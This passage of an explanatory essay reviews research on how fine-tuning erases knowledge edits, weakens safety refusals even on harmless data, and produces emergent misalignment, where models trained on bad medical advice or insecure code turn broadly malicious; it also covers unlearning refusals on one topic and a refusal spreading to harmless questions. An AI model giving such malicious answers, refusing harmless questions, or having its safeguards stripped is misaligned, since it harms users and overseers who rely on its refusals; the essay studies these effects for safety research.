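Most edits to GPT-J survived fine-tuning, but fine-tuning all the weights of Llama 2 erased most of its edits. In one case, edit success rose slightly after fine-tuning. Cheng and colleagues suggest that some edits had been blocking one another and that fine-tuning stopped this. Edits therefore don't decay at a single rate, and a test on one model is weak evidence about another.

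AlphaEdit may lose edits because of the way it protects other facts. It writes edits into directions that existing knowledge hardly uses. Cheng and colleagues reason that later training can overwrite those directions because doing so barely affects the loss. They also found that fine-tuning only the layers the editor had left alone could erase edits. In one test on Llama 2, this lowered edit success from 100% to 60%. An edit therefore depends on how the rest of the network processes it, as well as on the weights the editor changed.

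When an edit disappeared, the original answer did not always return. One edit changed a person's place of work from Paris to Philadelphia, but after fine-tuning the model answered London. This fits the earlier reasoning that an old answer returns reliably only if a general circuit keeps computing it. The tests included no computed answers, so they can't show whether edited exceptions to a rule would revert more reliably.

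*Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) compares how well edited and unedited facts survive fine-tuning. In GPT-2 XL, editing reduced the share of unedited facts that the model still knew from 100% to about 80%. Four kinds of later fine-tuning barely changed that share, but the edited facts did not last as well. Both kinds of fact depend on recall, so edits can be fragile for reasons unrelated to general circuits.

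### How refusals fare in later fine-tuning

Refusals, which are also constraints, can weaken even when the fine-tuning data contain nothing harmful. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, using models with 7 and 8 billion weights. They decoded each layer's vectors as if those vectors were final outputs. After harmless fine-tuning, the signal for refusing a dangerous request still grew through the middle and late layers, but the signal for complying rose earlier and ended higher. The models apparently still detected the dangerous requests, but fine-tuning had changed which signal was stronger. Consistent with this, a short period of fine-tuning on as few as 10 safety examples brought refusals back.

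This broadly supports the wrapper account, but one result is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers restored 96.9% of the preference for refusing by copying the vector after the final layer from the original model into the fine-tuned one. That vector almost fully determines the next word, so copying it would have restored the refusal wherever in the network the change had occurred. The damage also extended to general knowledge, where test scores fell by 14 to 16 percentage points in one family of models and by 3 to 5 in the other.

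A possible reason for the fragility comes from Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*. They assume that safe behavior depends on a few directions in which the loss curves sharply. Fine-tuning for an unrelated task should at first move the weights along other directions. But the pull of the new task changes as the weights move, and it can gradually turn toward the sensitive ones. A shift that starts with no speed and accelerates at a steady rate *γ* grows with the square of training time *t*. The damage grows with the square of the shift. If *λ* is the curvature, then in simplified form:

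$$\text{shift} \approx \tfrac12\gamma t^2, \qquad \text{damage} \approx \tfrac12\lambda\left(\tfrac12\gamma t^2\right)^2 = \tfrac18\lambda\gamma^2t^4$$

Doubling the training time would multiply the damage by 16, so a constraint could seem safe at first and then fail quickly. The result applies early in training and assumes a model that begins with ideal safety behavior. It also fits poorly with one measurement by Guo and colleagues, who found that safety training had made the curvature for refusals about a hundred times lower in most layers, and that it rose again in the last layers only after the harmless fine-tuning.

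Springer and colleagues' theory does not depend on whether the capability behind the constraint is general or memorized. It predicts trouble for any behavior that rests on a few sharp directions and that the later data do not exercise.

### Why narrow misalignment is hard to learn

Fine-tuning can also change a model's behavior far beyond the task in its training data. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported that training chatbots to write insecure code could make them give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, an effect they called emergent misalignment. Experts surveyed beforehand did not predict it.

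Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard*, investigated why training tends to produce the broad change. One of their datasets contained bad medical advice. A model could fit this data by giving bad advice only on medical questions, which they call the narrow solution, or by becoming harmful in general.

Ordinary fine-tuning produced the general solution. Mixing in good advice on other subjects did not solve the problem, because it either left the model broadly misaligned or stopped it from learning the medical task. The researchers therefore penalized changes outside medicine directly:

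$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{medical}} + \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}$$

The first term is the usual loss on the bad medical advice. *D*<sub>KL</sub>, the KL divergence, measures how far the model's output probabilities on other subjects have moved from the original chatbot's, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. The team's early results were:

| Training | Bad advice on medical questions | Misaligned answers to general questions |
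|---|---|---|
| Bad medical advice only | About 60% | About 40% |
| Heavily diluted with good advice on other subjects | Under 5% | 0% |
| Bad medical advice with the KL penalty | Up to 65% | 0% |

So a model can learn the narrow solution, but only if something keeps pushing it toward that solution. Soligo and colleagues compared the two solutions in three ways, using changes to the model that ranged from a single added vector to larger LoRA matrices.

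To measure efficiency, they scaled each fine-tuned change up and down and recorded the loss on the medical data at each size. The general solution reached a lower loss than the narrow one, usually with a smaller change to the weights. This resembles circuit efficiency in grokking, where training favors the circuit that needs smaller weights to give confident answers.

To measure stability, they mixed noise into the change:

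$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\;x + \varepsilon y$$

Here *x* is the learned change, *y* is noise at right angles to it, and *ε* sets the amount of noise. At every noise level, the loss rose more for the narrow solution.

The third test removed the KL penalty and continued training on the medical data. The narrow models became broadly misaligned again. Conversely, adding the penalty when training a broadly misaligned model eventually produced the narrow solution. Which solution lasted therefore depended on whether training included the penalty.

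With a weaker penalty, some models gave no misaligned answers to general questions until the researchers scaled up the fine-tuned change. These models had learned the general solution, but the penalty had kept it too weak to show in their answers. Testing the answers alone would not have distinguished these models from ones that had learned only a narrow change.

### The cost of a boundary

One possible reason for the preference is that the narrow solution needs a boundary between medical questions and everything else, and mistakes at the boundary are expensive. In an invented example, the general solution always gives the next word of the bad advice a probability of 0.5. The narrow one gives it 0.6 when it recognizes a medical question, but 0.001 in the 5% of cases where it fails to. Their losses are:

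$$-\log 0.5 \approx 0.69, \qquad -0.95\log 0.6 - 0.05\log 0.001 \approx 0.83$$

The narrow solution assigns a higher average probability, 0.57, but still has the higher loss. However, models are usually good at recognizing medical questions, so it is unclear whether they make enough recognition mistakes to explain the results.

The general solution may also benefit from an internal direction the model already has. Soligo and colleagues found that models trained on bad medical advice, insecure code and dangerous sports advice had all learned nearly the same direction, with cosine similarities above 0.8. Removing that direction made the models behave well again, even when it had been found using a different dataset. If pretraining has already produced such a direction, fine-tuning only has to strengthen it. Confining the bad behavior to medicine is an extra requirement, much as an exception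 is for a network that already computes sums.

*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* found no easy way around the preference by changing the learning-rate schedule. None of the 29 schedules tested improved behavior on other subjects while keeping training loss as low as before, but the tests covered only one model and one subject. Soligo and colleagues also warn that their measures lack a strong theoretical basis, and that they haven't tested whether the measures predict how a new fine-tuning run will generalize.

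### When one refusal affects others

Removing a constraint narrowly is also difficult. In *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment in LLMs*, Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2026) tried to stop two models from refusing requests on a single topic. When they targeted a general category of safety questions in Mistral 7B, refusals on a separate set of questions about religious bias fell from 96.5% to 39.5%, while refusals of toxic requests fell only from 100% to 96.5%. When they targeted cybersecurity instead, refusals on bias stayed at 94.5%.

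Mushtaq and colleagues attribute the difference to how the model represents the topics. Its internal vectors for safety overlapped with those for all the other topics, while those for cybersecurity overlapped mainly with those for safety. Including examples of proper refusals on the other topics during training repaired much, but not all, of the damage. This evidence concerns the locality of edits. Refusals on different topics evidently shared part of their mechanism, so an editor could not treat them as independent.

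### Fragile boundaries and sturdy dispositions

The misalignment results relate to grokking only by analogy, because neither the general nor the narrow solution shows a model replacing memorized answers with an algorithm. The word "general" also has different meanings in the two cases. A general circuit for addition computes answers for pairs of numbers that were not in its training data, while the general solution in Soligo and colleagues' work is a disposition that appears across subjects. The narrow solution is also general in the sense used for addition, because it gives bad advice on medical questions that were not in its training data.

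One of the team's early observations is more relevant. Models could also learn the narrow task by training repeatedly on about 4 examples with the smallest LoRA matrices, or 15 to 25 with larger ones. With more examples, they became broadly misaligned. This looks like the critical dataset size in modular addition, below which memorizing is more efficient, and larger matrices would have room to memorize more. But the models trained on few examples gave bad medical advice much less often, and some switched to Mandarin for their misaligned answers, so they may not have memorized the examples in the way the modular addition models did.

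On one reading, the results suggest that further training may erode the boundary of a narrow constraint, such as "refuse questions about this subject and answer everything else as before." How the constraint fails would depend on the later data. When Soligo and colleagues continued training on the same medical examples, the behavior spread to new subjects instead of disappearing. If a refusal spread in the same way, the model would start refusing harmless questions, which is a failure of locality. The model would lose the refusal altogether only if the later data no longer supported it.

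Broad constraints may be harder to remove than narrow ones. If a general disposition to cause harm is efficient and resists noise, a general disposition to avoid harm might have the same properties. Developers would then do better to train good conduct across many subjects than to add prohibitions one at a time. However, the models that became misaligned had already been trained to behave well in general, and fine-tuning on narrow data overturned that training. Resistance to random noise is also weak evidence that a disposition will survive fine-tuning, which changes the weights in particular directions rather than at random.

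Broad misalignment doesn't seem especially durable either. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports that models could be misaligned and realigned repeatedly, though the speed with which a few good examples seemed to realign them depended largely on differences in response length. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that training could reverse misalignment even when the new data didn't match the data that had caused it. It also found that misalignment spread easily between subjects when the task stayed the same. Changing the task generally reduced the spread sharply, although misalignment passed readily between giving advice and tutoring. How general the "general" solution appeared therefore depended on what the researchers varied.

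Modular addition gives a more direct reason to think that general circuits matter for constraints, though this reason is derived rather than shown by experiment. Suppose an added neuron gives "no answer" the highest score when the permission symbol is missing, and all later training examples include the symbol. Weight decay then shrinks the unused neuron, like the one added for 57 + 80, at the same rate whether the network memorized its sums or computes them. A memorizing network would gradually lose the sums missing from the new data, but a general circuit would keep all 12,769 as long as the data contained enough pairs to prevent ungrokking. The constraint would therefore fail no sooner in a network with a general circuit, but once it failed, that network could answer many more sums without the symbol.
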